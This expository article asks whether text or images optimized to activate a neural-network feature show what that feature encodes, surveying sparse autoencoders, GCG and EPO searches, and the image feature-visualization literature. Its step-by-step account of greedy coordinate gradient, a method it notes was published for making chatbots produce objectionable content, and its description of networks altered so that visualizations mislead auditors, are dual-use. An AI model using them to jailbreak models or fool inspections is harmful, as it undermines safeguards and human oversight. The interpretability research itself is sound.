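# Whether text optimized to activate a feature shows what the feature encodes

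## How text is optimized to activate a feature

Feature visualization is a way to study a neural network by building an input that activates a target inside the network as strongly as possible, then examining the input for clues to what the target responds to. The technique was developed mainly on image models, where it produces pictures. To produce text for a language model, a search algorithm changes a short passage piece by piece and keeps the changes that increase the target's activation. The resulting *optimized text* often activates the target more strongly than any sentence in a large corpus does. It is also often *gibberish*, a run of word fragments, stray punctuation and mixed languages that no reader can parse. Researchers disagree about whether such text shows what the target represents, and much of the disagreement depends on what exactly the search does.

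### Activations and features

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a vector, called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers that combine each one with information from other tokens. The vector that the model computes at one layer for one token is the *activation* at that point. In Pythia-12B, an openly available model with 12 billion parameters, the vector that one layer passes to the next has 5,120 entries. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most likely next token.

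A *feature* is whatever internal quantity a researcher chooses to study. It may be a neuron, which is a single entry of an activation, or a direction, which is a vector $v$ with as many entries as the activation $h$. The dot product $v \cdot h$ measures how far the activation points in that direction. Neurons are hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) summarizes this as a model representing more features than its activations have dimensions, so that the features lie along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. Those directions must also overlap slightly, since a space has only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions.

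The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the separate directions. It is a small second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$ is one *SAE latent*, and each latent above zero adds its own fixed direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, to the reconstruction $\hat h$. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes using many latents at once. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) reports that typically fewer than 1% of latents are above zero for a given input. This sparsity is meant to push each latent towards a single concept.

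A feature, whether it is a neuron, a direction or a latent, turns a text $t$ into one number, $f(t)$, called the feature's activation. The word "activation" by itself refers to the whole vector. A feature has a value at every token, so researchers have to choose which value to use as $f(t)$. Some use the value at the last token, and others use the highest value in the text.

### Labels from dataset examples

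Researchers usually find out what a feature responds to without optimization. They run the model over a large corpus, record $f$ throughout, and collect the passages where it is highest, called the feature's *dataset examples*. They then look for what the passages have in common. In two easy cases from Kim and colleagues, a latent active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" looks like a mathematics feature, and one active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" looks like a feature for typing errors.

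SAEs commonly have between 16,384 and 262,144 latents, too many for people to read through, so a second language model usually writes the labels. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) uses a typical procedure. For each latent, it gathers the 64-token windows in which the latent is active, then gives a language model the five with the strongest activations and five random others, along with the latent's value at each token. It includes the random windows because the strongest ones tend to resemble one another closely, and on their own would bias the label towards the surface wording they share.

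There are no known correct labels to check these against. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* that such labels also cover only the inputs that activate a feature, not its effect on the model's output. Their example is a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and would be labelled accordingly. When they artificially amplified the feature, the model's output shifted towards war. Together, these observations suggest that the feature promotes phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which nobody would have guessed from the input passages alone.

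### Two goals for a search

Optimization replaces the corpus with a search over possible texts. In its most common form the search looks for the text that makes one feature as large as possible:

$$t^* = \arg\max_t f(t)$$

The optimization does not constrain the rest of the activation, so two texts that give the feature the same value count as equally good, even if they put the model into otherwise quite different states.

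The other goal is to reproduce a whole activation. The researcher records a target vector $h^*$, usually from a real sentence, and looks for a text whose own activation comes as close to it as possible:

$$t^* = \arg\min_t \lVert h(t) - h^* \rVert^2$$

This search can stop when the error reaches zero, whereas in a maximization there is no way to tell whether a higher value remains to be found. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, started from the last-layer activations of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, at every position of ten-token passages from the web. With their most thorough settings, they recovered the exact text of 97.5% of 200 passages. They rely on a theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues that, under conditions GPT-2 satisfies, no two token sequences produce exactly the same full set of last-layer activations.

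### Why text is harder than images

An image is a grid of continuous values, so a program can compute how the feature would respond to a slight brightening of each pixel, brighten or darken all the pixels accordingly, and repeat. Text is made of discrete tokens, which can't be changed slightly. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) point out in *What does BERT dream of?* that a pixel can change gradually from green to red, but there is nothing sensible between the word "green" and the word "red". Trying every possible text is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $2 \times 10^{56}$ different twelve-token texts.

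The first attempts tried to make text continuous. One way is to optimize embeddings, which are vectors of numbers that a program can adjust as it would pixels. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tried this on a small model trained on image captions and found that the optimized vectors drifted away from every real word. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word's embedding was 0.24, where 1 would mean the same direction. Rounding such a vector to the nearest word loses most of what the optimization gained. They had more success with the Gumbel-softmax trick, which feeds the model a weighted blend of all the words in the vocabulary and gradually forces the weight onto one of them. For one neuron, the best five-word sequence in their corpus was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48.44. The optimized sequence,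 "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", reached 64.46. (The misspelling comes from the model's own dictionary.) Later work calls the second figure divided by the first the *activation ratio*. Here it is 1.33, and any ratio above 1 means that the optimized text activates the neuron more strongly than the best text in the corpus.

The same method largely failed on BERT, the much larger language model that Google had published in 2018. Bäuerle and Wexler started from sentences that already activated a neuron strongly, and often could not recover the starting activation, let alone exceed it. In one run, "hands" was the best word for the position under study, but its weight in the blend became very small early on and could not recover. For another neuron the best word was "for", and no word with a similar embedding activated the neuron nearly as strongly. A method that moves smoothly through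 embedding space can easily miss an isolated peak like that, because nearby points give little sign of it. Reconstructing the activation of an entire layer worked better, particularly for BERT's earlier layers.

### One step of greedy coordinate gradient

The approach that succeeded keeps real tokens in the prompt throughout and uses the gradient only to pick candidate token replacements. Its best-known form is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a method for finding strings that make chatbots produce objectionable content. When the goal is to activate a feature instead of producing a particular output, GCG works as follows.

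Write the current prompt as a table with one row per position and one column per vocabulary token. Each row is "one-hot": it holds a 1 in the column of the token actually present and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying a row by the embedding matrix gives exactly the embedding that the model would otherwise have looked up. The lookup has no derivative and the multiplication does. A single backward pass through the model therefore fills a second table of the same shape, whose entry $G_{ib}$ estimates how fast $f$ would rise if a little of token $b$ were blended in at position $i$. The estimated effect of replacing the present token $a$ with $b$ is

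$$\Delta f \approx G_{ib} - G_{ia}$$

This estimate comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which used it to fool a news classifier by changing single characters. Its appeal is that it needs little compute. A twelve-token prompt with a 50,000-token vocabulary has about 600,000 possible single-token swaps, and one forward and one backward pass give a rough value for all of them.

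GCG then shortlists replacement tokens for each position. $G_{ia}$ is the same for every candidate at a given position, so the algorithm ranks candidates by $G_{ib}$ and keeps the top $k$. *AutoPrompt* (2020) chooses candidates the same way when it searches for prompts that elicit a chosen answer. GCG next picks positions and shortlisted tokens at random to make a batch of new prompts, each differing from the current one in a single token. It runs the model on every prompt in the batch, measures the true $f$, and starts the next step from the best prompt. A full search takes several hundred steps or fewer.

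Running the batch matters because the gradient predicts the effect of a swap poorly. It describes an infinitesimal change, while a swap replaces the whole token. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) tested the gradient's predictions on 50 SAE latents of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, by sampling swaps from the top 1,024 tokens by gradient. The swaps that raised the latent were spread almost evenly across the ranks, so a token near the top of the shortlist was hardly more likely to help than one near the bottom. The largest improvements clustered near the top, and these occasional gains seem to account for most of the shortlist's benefit.

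These searches can also get stuck before finding the strongest input. When Cardoso and colleagues repeated GCG from an identical starting prompt, the activations it reached typically differed by a fifth of the activation of the strongest dataset example. Different starting prompts can produce a much wider spread. In sixty runs on one Pythia-12B neuron, the highest activation reached ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. One cause is that each step changes only one token. If a word consists of two tokens, replacing either alone may lower the activation, even if replacing both would raise it. The string a search returns is therefore a good input that one run happened to reach, and its activation is a lower bound on the feature's maximum.

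### Trading activation against fluency

GCG has no preference for readable text, and what it returns is usually gibberish. The sixty runs just mentioned come from Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, who extended GCG to give it such a preference. They call the result evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO), and its objective is

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} H\big(m(t_{\le i}),\, t_{i+1}\big)$$

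Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $m(t_{\le i})$ is the model's prediction from the text up to token $i$. The term $H$ is the *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that follows. Its average over the text measures how improbable the text is under the model. *Perplexity* is the exponential of that average; a perplexity of 72 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 72 equally likely tokens. The subtracted term is a *fluency penalty* with weight $\lambda$, so a change that adds one unit of average cross-entropy must raise $f$ by at least $\lambda$ to avoid lowering the objective. Cross-entropy is an imperfect measure of fluency, since a text that repeats one word can have very low cross-entropy.

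No single $\lambda$ suits every feature, so EPO uses several at once. Thompson and colleagues used eight values, spaced between 0.1 and 10, and a population of eight prompts. In each round, the algorithm makes 32 variants of each prompt by GCG-style swaps, 256 in total, and keeps the best-scoring candidate for each $\lambda$. Every 30 rounds, it discards all but one prompt and rebuilds the population to help the search escape local optima. With one prompt and $\lambda = 0$, EPO reduces to GCG.

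The output is a *Pareto frontier*, the set of prompts that no other prompt beats on both $f$ and probability. Along this frontier, prompts with a higher $f$ are less probable.

A full run of 300 rounds took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor. Scanning a corpus takes more computation at first, but one scan covers thousands of features, whereas optimization needs a separate run for each. Even at the 80 seconds per run that Cardoso and colleagues report for the smaller Gemma model, optimizing text for every latent in a 16,384-latent SAE would take one processor about fifteen days. This is a major reason dataset examples remain the standard method.

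### The "dog" frontier

One example from Thompson and colleagues shows the trade at work. The quantity they maximized was an output of Pythia-12B and not an internal feature, though the algorithm treats the two identically. It was the logit of "dog" as the next token minus the logit of its strongest rival:

$$f(t) = m(t)_{\text{dog}} - \max_{i \neq \text{dog}} m(t)_i$$

A value above zero means "dog" is the model's top prediction. The search rejected any prompt containing the letters "dog", because without this rule it often repeated the word. Five of the seven prompts on the frontier follow, with the average cross-entropy calculated from the perplexity.

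| Optimized text | Average cross-entropy | Perplexity | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| `animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a` | 4.28 | 72 | −1.58 |
| `animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your` | 4.51 | 91 | 0.97 |
| `canine not running is shown by 1. >The` | 5.34 | 208 | 3.24 |
| `canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The` | 8.81 | 6,718 | 4.57 |
| `canine reading Bh triv` … `The` | 9.84 | 18,840 | 4.62 |

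The first two rows differ only by one swap, "a" for "your". In the first row, "dog" is about a fifth as probable as the leading alternative. In the second it is 2.6 times as probable as the leading alternative, and in the last row about 100 times. At $\lambda = 10$ the second row has the best score of all seven prompts, at $\lambda = 1$ the third row does ($3.24 - 5.34 = -2.10$), and at $\lambda = 0.1$ the fourth does. The last row has the best score only when fluency has almost no weight.

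Twelve-token stretches of the Pile, the corpus on which Pythia was trained, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so Thompson and colleagues treat anything below 6 as normal. The first three rows fall within that range, though most people would not consider the third one English. The last row is more than five standard deviations above the average. Most of the gain in logit difference comes well before the last row. Between the third row and the last, the logit difference rises by 1.38 while perplexity rises ninetyfold.

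Anyone who knows that the target is "dog" can make sense of these strings. "Canine" and "animaux" (French for "animals") are related to it, and a final "your" or "The" needs a noun after it. A researcher studying an unknown neuron or latent has to infer the target from the string, which in the last row would mean picking out "canine" from the other tokens and trusting it as a clue.

Researchers use "encodes" in three senses, and whether text found in this way shows what a feature encodes depends partly on which is meant. In the first, a feature encodes what it responds to in *natural text*, which is text of the kind found in the model's training data. In the second, it encodes what it responds to in any text, including gibberish. In the third, it encodes what the model's later layers use it for when they compute the output.

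## The earlier dispute over optimized images

Researchers first argued about optimized inputs in work on image classifiers. The most common was Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet), trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The last layer of such a network has one output per class, so researchers know in advance what each output should respond to, which they don't know for a neuron inside a language model.

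### Why the first images were noise

The method comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a particular orientation. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, describe the equivalent for an artificial neuron, which is to look at the photographs in a dataset that most activate it. They note that when a photograph of a bird on a branch activates a neuron, the neuron may be responding to the bird or to the branch, and that the top nine photographs may show only one of several things that activate it.

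In 2009 Erhan, Bengio and colleagues optimized the pixels instead, starting from a random image $x_0$ and following the gradient of the feature $f$ in small steps of size $\epsilon$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial f(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

Optimizing an image for activation alone usually produces noise. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The image optimized for that output is a fine-grained pattern in which no person could find a pepper, but the network classifies it as a bell pepper. Starting from a photograph can be worse, because the result may be an adversarial example, such as a very slightly altered picture of a school bus that the network labels "ostrich".

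Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, the article behind the most widely used version of the technique, say they don't fully understand these patterns. They trace an important part of them to the way image networks shrink a picture. Some layers apply their filters only at every second position or so, and others merge each small block of values into one. The gradient passing back through these layers is spread unevenly over the pixels, in a checkerboard pattern that the optimization then amplifies. (Ordinary language models have no such layers, so gibberish in optimized text needs another explanation.) Olah and colleagues describe the patterns as a kind of "cheating", a way to activate neurons that does not occur in real life. They add that a long enough optimization also tends to bring out some of what the neuron detects, though noise dominates the picture.

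### What the priors do

The remedy was to make the search prefer natural-looking images. In its simplest form this means subtracting a penalty $R$, called a prior or regularizer:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(f(x) - R(x)\big)$$

EPO's fluency penalty has the same form. For images, Olah and colleagues sort the options into three families.

Frequency penalties act on the noise directly, by penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels or by blurring the image at every step, but they also suppress real edges. Transformation robustness means randomly shifting, rotating and rescaling the image before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. Even slight changes help a great deal. The third family uses a learned prior, typically a second network (the generator) that has learned to produce realistic images. The search then adjusts the generator's input instead of the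 pixels. This gives the most photographic results, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear which parts of the image came from the network under study and which from the generator.

Olah and colleagues' own method adds a change of coordinates. They describe the image as a sum of waves of different spatial frequencies, scaled so that every frequency has equal energy, and adjust the waves instead of the pixels. The best possible image stays the same, but the search reaches different images first. They could not tell whether the change only sped up the search or also steered it towards different images. The search has not converged after 2,560 steps, their usual number.

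"Feature Visualization" places methods for visualizing features on a scale, according to how strongly a prior pushes the result towards realistic images. Optimization without any prior is at one end and yields adversarial examples. Dataset examples are at the other end. They are perfectly realistic, but they also contain whatever tends to accompany the thing a feature responds to. A stronger prior therefore makes the result more realistic but also introduces more of these misleading correlations.

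Researchers still use this recipe. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies it to directions in activation space that stand for concepts such as "pool table" and "horse". Without a prior, maximizing similarity to a direction often produced high-frequency artifacts, as it had a decade earlier. With the 2017 method, the images showed exaggerated details clearly related to the concept.

### The argument from causes

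Dataset examples take less computation to find and are easier to read, so optimization needs some advantage over them. Olah and colleagues claim that optimization picks out what actually makes a neuron respond and leaves out whatever only tends to appear alongside it. If a neuron responds to birds, for instance, the photographs that activate it will often contain branches, because birds sit on them. Optimization changes a pixel only to the extent that the change raises the neuron's activation, and drawing a branch doesn't raise it. Whatever appears in the optimized image should therefore be something that affects the neuron's activation.

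Olah and colleagues optimized an image for one channel (a filter that the network applies at every position of the picture), and it showed the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. They then optimized several images at once, adding a term that rewarded differences between them. Some of these had no eyes, and one had edges curving upwards where the first image had only downward curves. They concluded that the channel responds mostly to the texture of fur. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The conclusion looks sound, but a reader who had seen only the first image would have believed that the eyes mattered. Correcting that belief took further images and a check against photographs, and the term that rewards differences can itself introduce irrelevant details, including eyes.

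Another channel responded to two kinds of animal face and also to car bodies. Olah and colleagues thought such cases suggested that neurons may be the wrong thing to study. They also acknowledged that optimization generally produces one extreme example, while a dataset also shows what activates a feature weakly or moderately. They concluded that feature visualization "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" by itself and needs to be combined with other tools.

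### Regularizers chosen by eye

Without regularization, optimized images look like noise, and researchers choose regularizers that make them legible. *Iterative Tweaking and the Interpretation of Feature Visualization* (Crook, 2021), an essay for the research group Explainable Intelligent Systems, develops this into an objection. Researchers change the procedure, look at the pictures, and keep the change if the pictures make more sense to them. Over many rounds, this optimizes the procedure for human intelligibility. Crook compares it to a psychologist adjusting an analysis until the result is significant. The pictures can suggest a hypothesis about a neuron, but their intelligibility cannot confirm that hypothesis, and still less the broader claim that networks learn features people can understand.

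Crook also questions the assumption that natural images contain no high-frequency patterns a network could use. Researchers rely on this assumption when they discard such patterns from optimized images as noise, but nobody has conclusively shown it to be true. If classifiers do rely on fine patterns that people overlook, a blurring penalty removes some of the patterns they respond to.

Researchers do tune these images in practice. For one illustration in *Don't trust your eyes*, a critique of the technique, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) stopped the search after 6, 32 or 512 steps, depending on which image looked best. They note that this matches the literature, which has no principled rule for when to stop.

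This objection is limited because researchers usually apply one procedure to every feature in a network. Tuning the procedure can make all the pictures look more natural, but it can't easily make one channel's picture a better guide to that channel than to its neighbours. Whether the pictures carry information about particular features is a separate question, which researchers can measure without asking anyone whether the pictures look meaningful.

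### What people can predict from the images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well optimized images help people predict what activates a channel of Inception-V1, compared with photographs. Participants saw some reference images that activated the channel strongly and some that activated it as little as possible. These were optimized images made by the 2017 method in one condition and photographs in the other. Participants then saw two new photographs, one from the top of the channel's range and one from the bottom, and had to pick the one that activated the channel more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

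In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% (±4) of the time with optimized images and 92% (±2) of the time with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to chance. With photographs, they were also more confident and answered correctly about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 participants, the same format gave a wider gap, with 72% accuracy for optimized images and 91% for photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy was 64% for optimized images and 73% for photographs.

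The 82% accuracy is evidence against part of Crook's objection, because people would have had to guess if the images were legible but uninformative. Two other comparisons bear on how representative the published pictures are. People did only slightly better on channels that Borowski and colleagues had picked as interpretable than on random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. People who knew image networks well did no better than people who didn't.

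The photographs may seem to have had an unfair advantage, since the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the goal is to explain how a network behaves on natural inputs, and that defenders of optimization had claimed it could find what a unit responds to more precisely because it isn't limited to natural images. That is a good reply if a feature encodes only what it responds to in natural inputs. The test doesn't settle the question if a feature encodes what it responds to in any input, because participants only had to predict responses to photographs. The task was also designed to be easy, using only the most extreme photographs, so 82% is closer to an upper bound than to a typical figure.

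The claim about causes needs a different test, since a person could match bird photographs to each other without knowing whether the bird or the branch mattered. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested it by altering images. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered up. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to say which copy activated the channel more. Someone who knows what causes the activation should be able to tell which square covers the cause.

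They recruited 323 people online, kept only those who passed checks on attention and understanding, and used 50 sets of answers for each of five conditions.

| Reference images | Correct |
|---|---|
| Optimized images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the key region | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Optimized images helped, but no more than photographs did. Simple rules that don't depend on the channel did almost as well. Choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible gave 63% accuracy, and so did choosing the copy whose square covered the plainer region.

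This is weaker evidence against the causal claim than it first appears. Two of the researchers who designed the task scored only 1 to 6 points above the online participants, so either none of the reference images reveal causes well or the task is too coarse to show it. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that fixed-size squares limit how precisely the relevant part of a picture can be covered. If a square hides a dog's eye along with half the face, the result can't distinguish a channel for eyes from a channel for faces. Results also varied widely between channels, from below chance for one to high scores for a few. The experiment found no support in human performance for the supposed advantage of optimized images, but showing that the images fail to isolate causes would require finer interventions than covering a fixed-size square.

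### Networks altered to mislead

Geirhos and colleagues altered networks in two ways and showed that a network's behaviour on photographs need not constrain its visualizations at all.

In one alteration, Geirhos and colleagues added a few units, which they call a fooling circuit, to Inception-V1. One of these units distinguishes photographs from the images that arise during optimization, and it correctly classified 99.5% of images it had not seen before. The altered output behaves as before when the input is a photograph, but takes its value from something else when the input is an optimized image. An output for "feather" can then respond to feathers in photographs while its visualization shows a donut or the Mona Lisa. When they replaced the visualization of every class in this way, accuracy on ImageNet's validation photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The small loss comes from photographs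 that the classifying unit mistakes for optimized images.

The other alteration needs no classifier. It relies on the fact that optimized images usually activate a feature much more strongly than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added "silent units" to ResNet-50, another standard classifier. These units stay at zero when activations are within the range that natural images produce. Above that range, they become active and control the optimization. With the units added, all 512 channels of one layer had nearly the same visualization, and accuracy did not change. Starting the search from a photograph instead of random noise gave the same result.

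Both networks show that visualizations can change completely while behaviour on natural images stays practically the same, so that behaviour does not determine the visualizations. Geirhos and colleagues also prove that a function's extremes alone do not determine its values elsewhere. How much this undermines feature visualization depends on what "encodes" means. The altered "feather" output does respond to donuts, but only in synthetic images. A visualization of a donut therefore accurately shows what raises the output when any input is allowed, but completely misrepresents how the output responds to photographs.

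*Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) shows that further training alone can produce this separation, without adding parts to the network. The training changed a feature's responses in regions of input space that natural images don't reach and left its other responses largely intact. The method worked on convolutional networks and on vision transformers, whose design is closer to that of language models. In the larger networks, however, the visualization only partly resembled the picture the researchers had chosen. The paper also proposes a simple defence that recovers what the feature originally responded to.

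Geirhos and colleagues note that someone with access to a network can also change which photographs in a dataset activate a feature most. These manipulations are a good reason for an auditor to distrust visualizations supplied with somebody else's network, but they can't show that a network nobody has tampered with processes optimized images in an unusual way.

### The path-similarity check

For that, Geirhos and colleagues compared activations inside an unaltered Inception-V1. If a visualization of "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, they reason, it should activate roughly the same units on its way through the network as photographs of cats do. At each layer $\ell$ they measured how similar the activations for two images were, using Spearman's rank correlation, which asks whether the same units rank high and low for both. They then placed the visualizations on a scale between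 two reference points:

$$s_\ell = \frac{r_\ell(\text{visualization, same class}) - r_\ell(\text{different classes})}{r_\ell(\text{same class}) - r_\ell(\text{different classes})}$$

Here $r_\ell$ is an average correlation, and "same class" and "different classes" on their own refer to pairs of photographs. A score of 1 means a cat visualization resembles cat photographs as much as those photographs resemble one another, and a score of 0 means it resembles them only as much as a photograph of a pizza or an aeroplane does.

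The score stayed around 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unusual image would do as badly as the visualizations by recomputing the two reference points with other photographs: ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set with the same classes, and NINCO, a set that contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of one class in these sets still resembled one another far more than visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs, so an image does not do as badly merely because it comes from outside ImageNet. However, NINCO photographs were compared with other NINCO photographs, while each visualization had to match an image of a different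 kind. Comparing photographs with, say, drawings of the same class would be a closer control.

The check covers only ten of the 1,000 classes, with ten visualizations of each, in a single network. It tests only outputs of the last layer, which Geirhos and colleagues chose because the right answer is known there. The result may not carry over to hidden features, which interpretability researchers mostly want to visualize and for which no list of correct photographs exists.

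The rise in the last third is also hard to interpret. An image optimized to raise the "cat" output must produce activations that raise it in the layers just before, so some similarity there is almost guaranteed. Geirhos and colleagues therefore caution that high similarity in late layers doesn't mean the network processed the images the same way up to that point. They accept low similarity in the early layers, since a visualization may reasonably differ from photographs in colour and fine texture. Their case rests mainly on the middle layers, which are supposed to respond to parts of objects.

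Defenders of optimization can partly explain even this result, because they claim that optimization leaves out things that merely accompany a cause. A cat visualization without a sofa or a carpet should activate fewer of the units that cat photographs activate, so it should score below 1 even if optimization works as intended. The correlation also counts every unit equally, whether or not the "cat" output depends on it. But these points explain a moderate score better than one near 0. If the visualization contained the cat's paws and ears in a form that the network processes as paws and ears, its activations should somewhat resemble those for cat photographs before the last third of the network.

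Geirhos and colleagues call the check necessary but not sufficient. If all the cows in the training data stand on grass and an output responds only to the grass, a realistic visualization of a cow in a meadow would pass the check but mislead viewers. Photographs pass automatically. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the difference in processing may explain why people learned more from photographs in the human tests. They recommend using visualizations for exploration, not confirmation, and always together with dataset examples.

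### Visualizations that stay close to photographs

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) comes nearest to a direct reply. It accepts the finding about conventional visualizations and changes the method. The search starts from a photograph $x_0$ and pays a price for moving the network's hidden activation $h_\ell$ away from the one that the photograph produced:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; f(x) - \lambda \lVert h_\ell(x) - h_\ell(x_0) \rVert$$

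With a moderate $\lambda$ and the penalty applied at an early layer, the result is the original picture with certain details exaggerated. When the paper repeats the path-similarity check on these images, their paths are like those of natural photographs. On average, they are even closer to the paths of photographs of the class than those photographs' paths are to one another. The paper calls these images "supernatural". With $\lambda$ at zero, they became more like ordinary visualizations.

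Part of this success is built in, since the penalty acts on the same hidden activations that the check measures. But the penalty can't explain all of it, because it only pulls an image back towards its starting photograph, which is no more typical of its class than any other. The additional similarity must come from the accentuation. At least for class outputs, then, an optimizer can raise a feature through hidden activations like those that natural images produce, although it doesn't do so by default.

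The paper also warns against reading too much into a natural-looking result. When the target was "school bus", one of the classes that a photograph of an iguana suppressed most, the search added school-bus details to the iguana. A viewer could easily mistake this for evidence that the network had detected something bus-like in the animal. The remedy is to display the changes only in regions that contributed to the feature's response in the original photograph, which requires a separate method for finding those regions.

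*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces maximization with matching the activations of reference photographs. The method runs the photographs through the network and records how strongly each channel responds across the picture. It then searches for an image whose channels have similar distributions of values. An image that repeats a pattern everywhere is penalized because it produces too many high values. For a class output, the references are random photographs of the class. For a hidden neuron, they are the image patches that activate it most. Those patches may share irrelevant backgrounds, such as the grass behind a bird's beak, so the method also weights each channel by an estimate of how much it contributes to the target neuron.

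The table below covers visualizations of ImageNet classes in ResNet-50. The first column gives the share of these that ResNet-50 assigned to the intended class, and the second gives the share that CLIP, a separate network that matches images to descriptions, assigned to it. "Fourier" is the method of Olah and colleagues. MACO, from 2023, fixes the strength of each spatial frequency to that of a typical image and optimizes the rest. DeepInversion matches certain statistics of the network's activations.

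| Method | ResNet-50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100.0% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% |

The low figures in the first column are surprising because the Fourier and MACO images were optimized for the same output that then failed to be the highest. Nguyen and colleagues had explained that an image that raises one class can raise a similar class even more, as with the hartebeest and the impala, both antelopes. Görgün and colleagues found that irrelevant details in the images also led the network to unrelated classes. They plotted the activations just before the last layer for five breeds of dog. The Fourier images of all five breeds fell on a single spot away from every real photograph, while VITAL's images lay in the middle of the correct clusters. In a study, 58 people described what the images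 showed without any hint, and their descriptions of VITAL's images were much closer to the true class than their descriptions of the others.

ResNet-50, the network DeepInversion's images were optimized for, classified them as intended every time, but CLIP did so less than a third of the time. A network's own classification of an optimized image is therefore weak evidence that other networks or people would interpret the image the same way.

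VITAL's images are easier to understand, but some of what they show comes from the reference photographs. Görgün and colleagues object to generator networks because nobody can tell which parts of a picture come from the generator. A similar doubt applies to a zebra built to match the statistics of zebra photographs. For a hidden neuron, the references are its dataset examples, so any accompanying detail that the weighting fails to remove will reappear in the optimized image. Both newer methods move towards the dataset end of the scale that Olah and colleagues drew in 2017. Their images are more realistic but less independent of natural data, and that independence was the original reason to optimize.

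## The case that optimized text reveals the feature

Researchers who optimize text for language models want the same independence from natural data. GCG and EPO measure the feature's activation on every candidate text, so researchers don't have to infer that the final text activates it. Cardoso and colleagues call this advantage "causal grounding" and contrast it with correlational explanations, which can look plausible even when a network's weights are random.

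They also apply the argument about the bird and the branch to text, where a concept may always occur in the same language. If every passage about falconry in a corpus were in German, a latent's dataset examples could not show whether it responded to falconry or to German. A search over possible texts could include English passages about falconry.

Thompson and colleagues add that the text that activates a feature most may not occur in the training data, and that a rare trigger may turn up only after scanning a very large corpus. Deployed models also receive text unlike their training data, some of it from people trying to make them misbehave. On the view that a feature encodes whatever it responds to in any text, such inputs count as much as ordinary sentences.

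### Which tokens cause the activation

A text can activate a feature strongly and still contain tokens that contribute nothing, because the search begins with random tokens and may never replace the ones that make no difference. In Thompson and colleagues' single EPO run on neuron 1 in layer 7 of Pythia-12B, four of the seven prompts on the Pareto frontier mention Dadaab, a refugee camp in Kenya, as in "The reason why Dadaab was created initially". The repeated word does not show that the neuron responds to refugee camps, since prompts from one run are derived from one another and may share a word only for that reason. The strongest prompt has "Horus" in place of "Dadaab", and its activation is 3.41, compared with 2.54 for the best prompt about Dadaab.

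Independent runs avoid this problem. A random twelve-token prompt has roughly a 1 in 4,000 chance of containing any particular token from a 50,000-token vocabulary. If a token turns up in many runs that started from different random prompts, something must have favoured it. People who hold this view think it was the feature, but it could also be the search, since a fluency penalty favours some tokens whatever the feature is.

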